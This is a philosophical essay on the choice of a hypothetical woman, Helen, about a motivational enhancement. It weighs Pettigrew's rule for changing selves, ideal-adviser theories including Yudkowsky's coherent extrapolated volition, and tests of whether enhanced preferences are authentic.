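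### Do the two selves use the same scale?

At *w* = 0.2, X beats M by 78 to 74. Now multiply all of enhanced Helen's ratings by 0.7. She would still rank everything in the same order and accept the same gambles, but her 90 for X becomes 63, and X's score falls to

0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 63 = 56.4,

which is below even R. On this scale X loses to M at every weight. A multiplier of 0.94 would already be enough to put M ahead at *w* = 0.2.

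We can't work out which multiplier is right from Helen's choices. The standard way to measure utilities is with gambles. Suppose we give the worst outcome 0 and the best 100. If Helen is indifferent between M for certain and a 70% chance of the best outcome with a 30% chance of the worst, M gets 70. But the 0 and 100 are arbitrary, as the numbers chosen for fixed points are in Celsius and Fahrenheit, so measuring each self this way doesn't put both on the same scale. The zero point matters too. Subtracting 10 points from every rating enhanced Helen gives would lower X to 70 at *w* = 0.2 and leave M at 74.

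A common scale makes sense only if the numbers assigned to both selves' preferences measure something real. Pettigrew thinks they measure the strength of desires, which he takes to be a real psychological quantity that affects how much people hope for something, how disappointed they are to lose it and what they will risk to get it.

One way to compare two selves would be to score each self's worst outcome 0 and its best 100. But if someone imagined a worse torture than any he had thought of before, his score for lemon ice cream would rise even though he liked it no more than before. This method would be especially unreliable for X, since enhanced Helen could probably imagine far better and far worse lives than Helen can today. The economist John Harsanyi suggested using empathy instead, by asking whether one would rather be this person in this situation or that person in that one, but Helen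 can't answer that if she can't imagine life after X.

Pettigrew's own method relies on comparing differences. After M, for example, Helen's rating of R would have dropped from 60 to 50. She might notice that this drop equals the amount by which she used to rate R below M. Two such judgments about different outcomes would fix the zero point and the size of the units.

This seems feasible for ordinary changes. After a few years in the police, Aneri could probably remember roughly how much she used to mind taking orders. X makes it harder because only someone who has changed can make the comparison, and nobody has taken X yet. People also tend to misremember how strong their past feelings were, which is what the method requires them to remember. An enhanced memory might solve that problem, but X would also change Helen's emotional range. If she came to feel disappointment far more or less intensely,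 it would no longer reliably show how much she wanted something compared with before.

In *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, Randell (2023) objects to using gambles at all in some of these cases. Mountaineers value a climb partly because it is dangerous, and a safe climb would be a different experience. She thinks some transformative choices are similar. A new teacher risks becoming as jaded as their colleagues, and can be proud of having faced that risk and still helped their students. The gamble method assumes that a chance is worth having only for what it might lead to, so it can't measure the value of an experience that is valuable partly because it is risky.

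Randell's objection makes Pettigrew's formula harder to use for transformative choices, the choices it was meant to help with. It doesn't refute the formula, because Pettigrew already accepts that gambles can mislead, just as a thermometer can.

### Setting the weights

Pettigrew thinks rationality puts very few limits on the weights. He offers some considerations for choosing them, mostly from Parfit's work on psychological connectedness. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) treated the connections between a person's earlier and later selves as a matter of degree. People usually share more memories, beliefs and hopes with who they will be next year than with who they will be in thirty years. Pettigrew thinks they may reasonably care more about the closer self, much as they care more about a close friend than about a stranger.

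On this view, the more X changed Helen, the less weight her enhanced self would get. But Pettigrew counts both shared memories and shared values as connections, and X might strengthen one while weakening the other. With a much better memory, enhanced Helen could remember today more clearly than Helen would in ten years without enhancement, even though she shared fewer of Helen's present values. How much weight she got would then depend on whether memories or values mattered more.

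A longer life could raise her weight. One version of the rule that Pettigrew accepts takes a plain average over every moment of a life, so a self that lasts longer counts for more. Suppose Helen has held her present values for 20 years and would live for *T* years after X. If each of those later years counts for a fraction *c* of a present one, then

*w* = 20 / (20 + *cT*).

X beats M if *cT* is more than about 53 years. (For simplicity, this uses the same weights for M. Different weights could change M's score by at most 5 points.) If every year counts equally, 60 years after X would be enough. If each enhanced year counts for only a tenth as much, Helen would have to live more than 533 years after X.

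Whether a long enough life would always make X win depends on how connectedness fades. Suppose the weight of a year starts at 1 and halves every 20 years. Even an endless life would then count for only about 29 years at full weight, so *w* would never fall below about 0.4 and X would never beat M. But if the weight levels off at a tenth, a long enough life would eventually outweigh any objection Helen has today. If someone were offered ten thousand years of a life she now detests, her present view might hardly count. Pettigrew denies that rationality requires equal weights because a person might then feel alienated from her own decisions, and the same worry applies here.

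Counting Helen's last 20 years is also controversial. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew disagrees in some cases. In his example, Blandine spent her youth practising music and studying hard so that she could support herself as a musician, but then lost interest in music and wanted to study physics. Her earlier sacrifices got her into university, so he thinks she owes her earlier wishes some weight, just as she would owe some to her grandmother's wishes if her grandmother had made the sacrifices. Similarly, if Helen spent ten years saving for X, her enhanced self might owe some weight to what Helen had wanted from it.

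### Ahmed's objection

Pettigrew reports that the philosopher Arif Ahmed objects to basing weights on connectedness. Many memories disappear within an hour, but few of those that last a year disappear in the next hour. The weight people give their later selves would therefore fall quickly at first and then more slowly. As time passed, they could reverse their preference between the same two outcomes, and somebody could exploit this by charging them for each switch.

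Pettigrew recognizes that his rule can have the same result when a person always favours whichever self is present. Suppose Helen always gives her present self a weight of 0.4. Today M scores 73 and X scores 66, so she would pay a small fee to have M instead of X. After M, if she no longer gives her original self any weight, staying there scores 75 and going on to X scores

0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 90 = 86.

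She would then pay a second fee to move to X, an outcome she could have chosen at the start without paying either fee.

Pettigrew accepts that this can happen but denies that it makes her irrational. Suppose someone pays in the morning for a ticket to *Hamilton* instead of taking a free one to *In the Heights*, then pays in the afternoon to swap it for the *In the Heights* ticket. This person has also lost money by changing their mind. If that made them irrational, any change of preference would be irrational.

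This reply works well for people who change their minds unexpectedly, but less well for Helen, who can already predict that M will make her want X. She could avoid paying twice by considering today where M is likely to lead, but M might then look less attractive.

### How much guidance the rule gives

The rule's answer can depend on how much detail Helen includes when she describes the outcomes. Pettigrew illustrates this with a decision about adopting a girl, Sophie. If he describes the outcome only as becoming her parent, adopting her scores 2 and not adopting her scores 1. But if he lists Sophie being an introvert and Sophie being an extrovert as separate outcomes, and his feelings about each would change as he got to know her, then adoption scores 0 with the numbers he chooses.

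His solution is to describe the outcomes in enough detail to include everything any of his selves would care about. Helen may be unable to do this for X, since her enhanced self might care about things she can't yet understand.

Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that the rule gives little practical guidance because it allows almost any weights, but doubts that any other work in decision theory could do much better. Pettigrew accepts that our duties to our other selves don't settle exactly how much weight each should get. But Helen doesn't need an exact figure. If the common scale is right, M wins whenever her present self's weight is above 3/11, so she only has to decide whether that self deserves more than about a quarter of the total weight.

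Burri is less convinced that connectedness should guide the weights. She imagines Fernanda, who wants to spend a tenth of her retirement savings on quirky portraits but knows that once she retires she will prefer to give the money to charity. If Fernanda has to make a binding choice now, connectedness favours the portraits. Burri thinks one could reasonably argue that Fernanda's later values deserve more weight because they are morally better.

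Helen could likewise give her enhanced self more weight if X would make her a better person. But she would need a standard for what counts as better, and her present and enhanced selves might disagree about that too.

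## What you would want if you were wiser

Any mistakes behind Helen's ratings also affect their average. Another approach uses her idealized preferences, meaning what she would want if she knew all the facts and were thinking clearly, rather than the preferences of either of her actual selves.

### From full information to an ideal adviser

People's wants often change as they learn more, and the change usually looks like progress. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, gives the example of a thirsty person who no longer wants a drink after learning that the glass contains poison. He adds that he would be less tempted to leave philosophy to become a lifeguard if he learned that lifeguards earn even less.

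The idea goes back at least to Henry Sidgwick, who in 1874 considered defining a man's future good as what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the results of every action open to him. In 1979 Brandt developed a theory of this kind, which asked which of a person's desires would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts.

In the simplest version, something is good for a person if she would want it when fully informed. Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013), in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, point out a problem with this. Someone who wants to see a film has good reason to look up when it starts, but her fully informed self already knows and so has no wish to look.

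In 1986, the philosopher Peter Railton avoided the problem by asking what a person's fully informed self would want their actual self to want. The fully informed self advises someone who knows less and has different needs. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, calls such theories Ideal Advisor theories.

Suppose Helen after X is the adviser. She rates X at 90 and M at 30. She rates M so low because she would find life after M cramped, but Helen wouldn't find it cramped if she had taken only M. A concert pianist choosing a piano for a beginner doesn't pick the one she would most like to play herself. So the adviser might use the 75 that Helen would give M while living it.

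X is harder to advise on. The 90 measures how well X suits someone who already has the motives it produces, but the adviser is thinking about Helen, who loves her brother and doesn't want to stop. If the adviser thinks this matters a great deal, she might score X at only 50 for the present Helen. The adviser would then want Helen to want M, even though she would never give up X herself. Another adviser might care less about Helen's attachments and score X at 80. Railton's theory allows either verdict, depending on what the ideal self wants for Helen.

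### Understanding more and wanting something else

The adviser Railton described has full and vivid information and makes no errors of reasoning. Helen after X doesn't quite fit this description, because X would also change her basic preferences. To idealize her in Railton's sense, we would have to keep what X taught her and remove any other change in her motives.

Suppose that better understanding accounts for a fraction *k* of the difference between her ratings now and her ratings after X, and that the fraction is the same for every outcome. Idealized Helen would then rate the options as follows:

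- R: 60 − 40*k*
- M: 70 − 40*k*
- X: 30 + 60*k*

X ranks above M if *k* is above 0.4. When *k* is 0.25, M leads 60 to 45, and when *k* is 0.5, X leads 60 to 50. So Helen's idealized ranking could agree with either of her actual ones, and a defender of this approach needs a way to estimate *k*.

In a comment on Muehlhauser and Williamson's post, Yudkowsky outlines how an AI might work out what a person would want if she knew more. The AI would build a model that predicts her decisions, then separate what she wants for its own sake from what she believes. It would replace her beliefs with its own more accurate ones and run the model again. If she were about to drink bleach because she thought it was water, the model would now predict that she chooses water. Yudkowsky admits that human decision-making is too messy for the separation to be so simple.

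Helen may be able to learn what life after X is like only by having the new emotions X would give her. If so, the AI can't give its model of her that knowledge without also changing the model's motives.

### Bostrom's argument that posthuman values may already be ours

On Lewis's theory, Helen's values are what she would want to want under ideal conditions. This gives a reason to think that *k* might be large. Bostrom, who adopts the theory for his argument, compares people today to chimpanzees, which can't understand human ambitions, philosophy or the subtleties of human relationships. Helen may similarly lack the faculties to appreciate some of what X offers. Those things could still be values for her now, because she is already disposed to want them if she understood them.

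If this is true of X, Helen could take it without giving up her present values, and the procedure would let her realize them more fully. That would answer the objection from defenders of present values that X serves somebody else's values.

But Bostrom claims only that some posthuman values *may* be of this kind. Helen could say the same about any life she can't understand, including a terrible one. Vaccari's objection that unknowns can't be reasons is too strong, because it can be sensible to choose an unfamiliar experience that has a high enough chance of being good. But Bostrom's argument doesn't show that X has such a chance, so it gives Helen a reason to investigate X and much less reason to take it.

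### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, by Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), recommends theories of idealized preference as a promising basis for programming advanced AI. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is one such proposal. It concerns humanity as a whole, but an AI could apply the same method to one person, which Muehlhauser and Williamson call Personal CEV. The AI would make a model of Helen, change it in certain ways and identify the resulting preferences.

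Two of the changes are close to what Railton asked for. The modelled Helen would know more, as Fred would if somebody told him which box held the diamond. She would also think faster, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better. He imagines someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, this person would see how to do it with only three ropes and a teddy bear.

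The AI would also make the modelled Helen more like the person she wishes she were. Yudkowsky illustrates this with another story about Fred, who has decided to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that he just hates Steve, but also that he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes one day to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. This hope will grow stronger even after he stops believing in such beings. When the AI reduces the hatred in its model, the modelled Fred is horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

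Information alone might not have had this effect, because Fred could learn that he hated Steve and go on hating him. The AI had to change an emotion. If a doctor made the same change to Fred himself at his request, it would be a motivational enhancement. CEV carries out the enhancement in a model of Fred, then uses the result to decide what to do for the real Fred, who still hates Steve. Yudkowsky comes close to this comparison when he suspects that, if people routinely modified themselves, we would regard Fred's later regret about the murder as much like his regret at choosing the wrong box.

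So before the AI can use an idealized Helen to judge a change in her motives, it has to decide which motives to change in the model. Under CEV, it would go by what she wishes about herself. Suppose Helen wishes she were less envious of her gifted colleagues, and envy is part of the reason she wants M. Without the envy, her rating of M might fall from 70 to 55, and she would prefer to stay as she is. But her wish to be less envious wouldn't justify giving the model all the motives that X would produce.

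A person's wishes about herself may also be mistaken. A man brought up to be ashamed of his tenderness might wish he were tougher. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, lists greater self-knowledge and self-control among the changes. It acknowledges that this raises the question of which parts of the self should control which others.

Yudkowsky includes "had grown up farther together" because people develop by talking to one another, and he doesn't want the AI to predict what someone would become by making decisions alone in a padded cell. The modeled Helen might change her mind about X after long conversations with a model of her brother. He might persuade her that he would manage well without her, or make her see how much he would lose. Other people can also make a person worse, so Yudkowsky allows CEV to leave out some social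 influences.

### When the AI should hold back

Yudkowsky describes three problems that can make an extrapolation less trustworthy, and two of them are *spread* and *muddle*. *Spread* means that the result is unpredictable. If Helen's model preferred X in half of the AI's simulations and M in the other half, her volition would have a lot of spread. *Muddle* means that a person contradicts herself. Bykvist's marriage case, in which the person would regret either choice, is an example, but Helen's choice between R and X isn't.

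*Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. At a short distance, she would readily agree once she heard the explanation. At a medium distance, she would need a long education before the answer seemed obvious in retrospect. At a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible. If the idealized Helen preferred X because of emotions that no human has had, that preference would be at a long distance from Helen today.

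Yudkowsky thinks that the more distant a future self is, the less weight its preferences should carry, and that this weight should fall much faster for recommendations than for warnings. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's unimaginably distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for no reason anyone today could understand. He doesn't think this is a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but he thinks it probably is a good reason to stop them destroying the cheesecakes they have. By the same reasoning, a distant future Helen's enthusiasm for X would give the AI little reason to push the present Helen into it, but a better reason to warn her if the clinic offered a form of M that permanently ruled out X.

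Yudkowsky is stricter about human helpers. He says a helpful friend shouldn't go beyond what the other person would readily agree to, because humans are bad at extrapolating and too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his answer. Yudkowsky thinks AI calls for different precautions. When spread and muddle are too great, an early AI of this kind should leave the problem open and call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess. In a later clarification quoted in a LessWrong entry, he says the AI should act only on the coherent parts of an extrapolated volition and keep options open elsewhere.

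### Why the ideal self should have any authority

Suppose the AI follows all these instructions and reports that the idealized Helen wants X. Helen could reply that she doesn't see why she should care. Rosati argues that what is good for a person must connect with what that person cares about, according to Norlin's (1995) review of her paper. *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Murphy 1999) compares Rosati's objection to the familiar one that a contract between hypothetical people may not bind real ones.

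The objection affects the theory's main attraction. People turn to idealized preferences partly because they want the standard for judging a life to come from the person living it. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the underlying intuition that this standard shouldn't be completely alien to the person's own ends. If idealization changes Helen enough, the resulting standard may be completely alien to her own ends.

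Rosati also complains that full-information theories identify a person with her current motives, though her ideals may conflict with them. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are part of her motivational system too. CEV's use of Helen's wishes about herself fits this reply well. CEV gives her idealized self authority when that self differs from her in ways she already hopes to change, but not when the difference has another source.

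A bolder reply is to reject Rosati's starting point, that something can be good in itself for a person only if that person is capable of caring about it. Sarch (2010) concludes that none of Rosati's five arguments for this claim succeeds. If he is right, X might be good for Helen even if she could never come to care about what it offers. But this reply is awkward for ideal-adviser theories. If what is good for Helen doesn't have to connect with anything she could care about, we need another reason to work out her idealized preferences.

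The philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates the difficulty by taking full information literally. A mind that could hold all that information would be nothing like a human one, so he imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. It can't explain why, except to say that the result is a bit like happiness, and it warns him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith doesn't know whether to believe it. He also asks if someone deciding whether to put down a dog should consult the godlike mind the dog would become with full information.

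Unlike the dog, Helen can decide which kinds of change would make her a better judge, and she can agree in advance to trust the result. That would give the idealized self some authority, but the authority would come from Helen's present values.

### Can one adviser compare every life?

To advise Helen, the ideal self has to compare life after R, M and X. This seems to require what Rosati calls a "birds-eye point of view", which takes in how each possible life would look to the person living it. David Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody could occupy this standpoint. Muehlhauser and Williamson explain that he starts from the claims that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave her unable to experience another without bias.

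Sobel thinks amnesia is the most plausible way around this. The adviser lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and recovers all her memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a life may be very different from living it, especially if she now sees everything from another point of view. The process might also drive her mad. If we require her to stay sane, she may no longer be enough like Helen to advise her.

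Remembering several whole lives in detail would also require a memory far beyond the human range. The adviser would therefore resemble Helen after X more than Helen today, and might not judge neutrally between them. Sobel fears that an adviser used to such perfection might decide that her ordinary self would be better off dead, much as we might feel about our own lives after severe brain damage. Helen after X already rates R at only 20. In a passage that Murphy quotes, Sobel adds that the human limits removed by idealization help shape what people can value. For example, Helen may value her brother's patience partly because she often needs help.

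He also objects that Helen's idealized views would vary over time. The ideal version of Helen at thirty might disagree with the ideal version at sixty, and it seems arbitrary to listen to only one of them.

Muehlhauser and Williamson reply that these objections are more serious for a definition of value than for a method of estimating it. Railton was trying to define a person's good, so his theory has to give a plausible answer in every case. Personal CEV only has to help an AI find out what matters to Helen, and it can be useful even if sometimes wrong.

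Muehlhauser and Williamson also suggest replacing the single adviser with a parliament, an idea they take from Bostrom. The AI would simulate many versions of Helen, extrapolated from different times in her life and along different paths, and let some of them vote and trade with one another. No member would have to live every life, so none would need amnesia, and voting would combine their conflicting voices. Muehlhauser and Williamson think this avoids all of Sobel's objections except perhaps the worry about being better off dead.

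The parliament also has problems. Its members would lack the experience to compare every life, and if most of the possible Helens were mad, a random selection would give them control of the decision. The simulated Helens might be conscious beings to whom the AI's makers had obligations. And somebody would have to divide the seats between versions extrapolated from Helen today and versions extrapolated from Helen after X, which is very like choosing the weights in Pettigrew's rule.

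The voting rules matter too. In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky accepts Thomas Cederborg's objection to rules under which a randomly chosen member takes over if the members can't agree. If 1% of the members genuinely want an outcome that is 100 times as bad for the others as the best outcome is good, the others might give in to all their demands rather than risk one of them being chosen.

### Circularity, indeterminacy and passivity

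All these procedures depend on choices about how to idealize a person, and Carlsmith argues that those choices are hard to justify without circular reasoning. If the AI uses Helen's present attitudes to choose a procedure, her views about procedures don't get the scrutiny that her other views receive, and they may conflict with one another. If it uses her idealized attitudes, it first needs a procedure for finding them. Requiring the resulting self to approve of the procedure doesn't help, since a procedure that brainwashed Helen might also lead her to call it a way of becoming wiser.

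The philosopher David Enoch raised a related puzzle in 2005. People want fresh batteries in a watch because the watch is meant to track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, nobody would need to change the batteries. Similarly, if only Helen's own attitudes make her values correct, it isn't obvious why those attitudes need improving. The puzzle doesn't arise in cases like Fred's, because he wants the diamond and better information helps him get it. It is harder to answer when idealization changes what someone wants for its own sake.

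Even an agreed procedure may not give a definite result. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or bad logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hasn't read it may regard it as brainwashing, but after reading it would regard it as a revelation. The AI has to decide whether the ideal self has read the book. Two models of Helen could also end up with different values because they learned the same facts in a different order.

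One reply is to tolerate some vagueness. Carlsmith points out that very few of his plausible idealized selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks, however much they disagreed about other things. If nearly all the idealized Helens preferred M to R but were divided about X, the AI could recommend M over R with some confidence and say it had no answer about X. Further reflection might or might not lead them to agree about X.

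Carlsmith's last worry is that the approach makes people too passive. If Helen already had full information, advice to do whatever she would do with full information would not help her, because she would still have to choose. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his idealized self might turn out to be a villain like Voldemort. Carlsmith thinks his friend could simply reject that self and its values. On this view, idealized selves are advisers whom people can ignore. This is compatible with Muehlhauser and Williamson's defence, since an AI could give Helen its best estimate of what she would want and leave the decision to her.

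The adviser Carlsmith trusts most is an imagined ghost of himself with unlimited time and patience, which can go anywhere, see other people's lives clearly and watch how different choices would turn out. It isn't much cleverer than he is, and it can't alter its own mind. Helen could ask her AI to model a ghost like this for her, and she would probably understand its advice. The ghost could watch her whole life after X from the outside, but because its mind is human, it might understand little more of that life than she does now.

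## Whether the changed preferences are the person's own

Helen's AI could take her preferences as they are and discard any that aren't really hers, instead of working out what she would want if she were wiser. The 90 she would give X afterwards would count only if the preferences behind it had come about in the right way. Otherwise only her present ranking would remain, and she would take M.

Bioethicists began arguing about authenticity in this sense after 1993, when the psychiatrist Peter Kramer published *Listening to Prozac*. He described shy, easily hurt patients who became so confident on the drug that some asked to stay on it after their depression had lifted. Erler (2013) cautions in *Authenticity and the Ethics of Self-Change* that these may not be cases of enhancement, since some of the patients could have been mildly depressed for most of their lives.

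### One prescription, several verdicts

In *Enhancement Technologies and Human Identity*, DeGrazia (2005) imagines a healthy man called Chris who wants to be more outgoing and to stop second-guessing his decisions and other people's motives. After years of psychotherapy, he would like to try an SSRI antidepressant such as Prozac or Paxil.

The best-known doubts about prescriptions like this one come from the bioethicist Carl Elliott. His strongest argument, according to the encyclopedia entry *Authenticity* (2014), is that people sometimes feel out of place because something in their lives really is wrong. If Chris is anxious because his colleagues are ruthless, his anxiety is a clue that something is wrong with his job, and he might lose that clue by taking the drug.

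Elliott doesn't conclude that Chris must refuse. Erler finds him ambivalent about whether enhancement as such makes people inauthentic. In *Enhancement Technologies and the Modern Self* (2011), Elliott says that people make their selves as well as discover them. He quotes the American football player Ricky Williams, who took Paxil for social anxiety and said he could then "start acting like the real Ricky Williams". Williams was a spokesman for the manufacturer, which advertised Paxil with the slogan "Relieve the anxiety; reveal the person". Elliott takes such remarks as expressions of the moral ideal of being true to oneself, and warns against reading them as literal reports of what a drug did. He also worries that if many people treat their shyness because others look down on it, the remaining shy people may feel even more ashamed.

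DeGrazia thinks it would be acceptable for Chris to take the drug. He distinguishes numerical identity, which is being the same individual over time, from narrative identity, which is how a person sees himself, including his central values and the story he tells about his life. It would be terrible if the drug destroyed Chris and replaced him with someone else, but Chris would remember his old life and keep most of his intentions. Only his narrative identity would change, as it would have if his psychotherapy had worked. DeGrazia also asks whether some traits are so central that nobody should alter them, and finds no good case for protecting personality or psychological style. On his view, a project of self-change is authentic if it is autonomous and honest. If Chris doesn't identify with his anxiety, he isn't betraying himself by getting rid of it.

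The philosopher Neil Levy argues that Chris could take the drug even if he has a true self to discover. He compares users of such drugs to transgender people who have surgery so that their bodies will match who they already are. Some of Kramer's patients likewise said they were no longer themselves without Prozac. If Chris said this, Elliott's side would have a reason to approve, but his statement would be weak evidence because the drug would already have changed him.

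Erik Parens points out that both sides want Chris to live a life that is his own. Critics of enhancement tend to stress gratitude for what people have been given, while enthusiasts stress the freedom to remake it. Parens thinks most people are drawn to both. His view explains why Chris might be both eager and uneasy about filling the prescription, but it doesn't settle whether he should.

Ineke Bolt objects that DeGrazia can't explain why people mind so much when a technology changes who they are. Chris might approve of his new confidence and still feel that he had lost something important. Erler argues that theories of self-creation give the wrong answer in some cases and that existing theories of the true self are also unsatisfactory, so he offers a new one based on narrative identity. In an earlier article, he suggested that people shouldn't give up a central trait just because doing so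 is tempting, unless the change grows out of a commitment they already had. Chris's years in therapy are good evidence of such a commitment. A man who had always valued his reserve and took the same drug because his firm promoted extroverts would have a weaker case.

Helen would have trouble defending a choice of X under either DeGrazia's or Erler's standard, because it doesn't fit her present values. But both standards are mainly for judging the choice. To use authenticity as a filter, Helen's AI also needs a test for the preferences she would have afterwards.

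### Tests for a preference

The philosopher Alfred Mele devised a case that helps compare such tests. Ann is an extremely hard-working philosopher who developed her devotion to work over many years. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but cares more about other things, until their dean hires brainwashers who secretly give her Ann's values overnight. Beth now loves her work as much as Ann does and is glad of it. Most people would say that Ann's devotion is her own and Beth's isn't. A good test should agree, and should also count the changed preferences of Chris, who chose his drug, as his own.

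Harry Frankfurt's test is whether a person wholeheartedly endorses the desire she acts on, meaning that she wants to have it and has no mixed feelings about it. Beth, who was brainwashed, passes as easily as Ann, who wasn't, because the brainwashers gave Beth the endorsement along with the desire. Frankfurt accepted results like this because he thought the causes of a desire didn't matter if the person identified with it. Someone who changed willingly can also fail the test. If Chris enjoys his new confidence but sometimes misses his old caution, he isn't wholehearted, even if he would never go back.

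John Christman holds that a desire is a person's own if she wouldn't reject it after undistorted reflection on how she came to have it. Beth would probably be furious with the dean, so her new desires would fail this test, but they could pass if she were grateful instead. Pettigrew imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to get someone to adopt a child. When the new parent finds out, he says he is happy they did it, because he loves the child so much. Christman could reply that the manipulation has distorted the parent's reflection, but he would then need a way to tell distortion from an ordinary change of heart. His test can also be too strict. If Chris learned that he had come to dislike his shyness only because his father mocked it, he might reject that history and still have good reasons to want to be confident.

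In Mele's view, Beth's problem is that the brainwashers bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life and left her with values she can't shed. He makes an exception for people who arrange the bypassing themselves. This covers Chris, who asked for a drug that acts on his brain without giving him any reason to relax. If bypassing were the only test, a man would also count as autonomous after an advertiser frightened him into taking the drug with misleading stories about shyness, because the advertiser influenced him through his reasoning. Mele therefore adds that an autonomous person's beliefs must allow her to deliberate in an informed way.

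The implications of Mele's exception are less clear when an enhancement has unexpected effects. In Varelius's *Can self-validating neuroenhancement be autonomous?* (2019), a character named Kelly has a procedure to make her more creative, quicker and more cheerful. It works, but it also gives her a new personality that she hadn't arranged, and she likes that personality because the procedure changed her. Writing about a patient in a similar position, the philosopher Karsten Witt argued that the patient's approval wasn't his own, because a medical intervention had produced it without any rational deliberation.

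Varelius replies with the story of Kelly's husband Larry, who gave up junk food, took up jogging and yoga, and began sleeping eight hours a night. After several months he, like Kelly, was more creative and cheerful, and had a new personality that he hadn't expected and now liked. Food, exercise and sleep changed his brain without going through his reasoning, yet few people would deny that his approval was his own. Larry's change was slower than Kelly's and took more effort, but Varelius thinks neither fact makes it less direct. He concludes that Kelly's approval can be autonomous too, and so can that of Mike, who foresaw every change. Helen is in the same position as Mike because she has her AI's forecast.

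The comparison is a good reply to Witt, but it leaves open whether the procedure would have made Kelly approve of whatever personality it gave her. Larry's new diet could hardly have done that to him.

Pettigrew raises, but doesn't solve, a problem about when people must endorse a preference to count as autonomous. If they need only endorse it while they have it, an addict who approves of his craving qualifies. If they must endorse it beforehand, many contented parents don't qualify, because they didn't want a parent's preferences until they had a child. Chris would meet the requirement at either time, but Helen would meet it only afterwards.

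The table shows the results of these tests for all three people, assuming Helen knowingly takes X despite her rating of 30 and is wholeheartedly glad afterwards.

| Test | Chris | Beth | Helen after X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholehearted endorsement (Frankfurt) | Passes if he has no mixed feelings | Passes | Passes |
| Non-rejection of the history (Christman) | Passes if he accepts how he came to want the change | Fails if she resents what the dean did | Passes if she accepts how she changed |
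| No bypassing she didn't arrange (Mele) | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Endorsement in advance | Passes | Fails | Fails |

### Whether the new attitude responds to reasons

Gordon (2022), in *Cognitive enhancement and authenticity*, suggests testing a person's attitudes without first settling what her true self is. She starts from four conditions that David Wasserman and Matthew Liao proposed for emotions produced by drugs. In Chris's case, they would mean roughly this:

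- His calm should give way if his circumstances change, for example if his firm announces redundancies.
- He should worry more about losing his job than about losing his umbrella.
- He should still be able to feel other things, such as sadness at a friend's bad news.
- He shouldn't feel like a stranger to himself, which is why Wasserman and Liao want people to have sought such changes deliberately.

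Gordon adapts the conditions to beliefs. A brainwashed person would keep the implanted belief despite good evidence against it, so the belief isn't authentic. A drug that only helped people remember what they had learned would meet the conditions, since they could still change their minds.

Helen could apply this test to the clinic's procedure for making her rate her unchanged life at 95. If she arranged the procedure herself and was wholeheartedly pleased with it, Frankfurt and Mele would have to accept her new rating. But the rating would fail Gordon's test if she would still give it after her friends had left and she had run out of work. The rating of 90 for X would deserve more trust if it fell when life after X went badly.

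But responsiveness to reasons isn't enough. Beth might lose interest in philosophy if someone convinced her it was all nonsense, so her devotion could respond to reasons even though the dean had no right to give it to her.

### Moral enhancement and the freedom to do wrong

Some motivational enhancements would aim to make people behave better. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that such moral enhancement may be urgently needed, because technology is giving small groups the power to kill enormous numbers of people, while human sympathies evolved for life in small communities. They thought there would be strong reasons to make moral enhancements obligatory if researchers developed safe and effective ones.

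John Harris objected in 2011 that such enhancements would take away the "freedom to fall", a phrase he adapted from Milton's *Paradise Lost*. He sees no virtue in doing what one can't help doing, and thinks people need to be free not to do what they know is right. He would rather improve people's conduct through education and better reasoning.

Persson and Savulescu reply that a very kind person may be unable to bring herself to do something cruel, and nobody thinks this makes her unfree. Others who became as kind as she is would act for the same reasons she does. Varelius makes a similar point with the example of John, who by reasoning alone acquires exactly the character Kelly has. If Kelly can no longer choose wrongly, neither can John, but it would be strange to say that he lost his autonomy by reasoning.

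These are good replies if the enhancement works by changing what someone cares about. Harris has a stronger case against Persson and Savulescu's imaginary God Machine, a computer that monitors everyone's thoughts and changes a person's mind whenever he is about to decide to commit murder. Persson and Savulescu accept that the machine would limit freedom but think preventing murder could be worth it. By Mele's test, the would-be murderer's change of mind is not his own, since he neither arranged it nor had any chance to control it. Helen's loyalty could still be her own if X made her so compassionate that she could never betray a friend, but if X contained a device that deleted each disloyal thought as it formed, her loyalty would come more from the device than from anything she cared about.

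### What people count as the true self

*Preferences for psychological enhancements* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) reports four studies of young, healthy people's willingness to take enhancing drugs. Participants were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to a person's identity, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as concentration.

Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) lists the 19 traits participants ranked. Kindness ranked as the most fundamental, followed by empathy and self-confidence, while reflexes and rote memory ranked as the least. Participants' most common worry was about authenticity. They would probably have worried little about the better memory Helen would get from M, and much more about the changes X would make to her emotions. Chris wants more self-confidence, which is the kind of change that makes people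 most uneasy.

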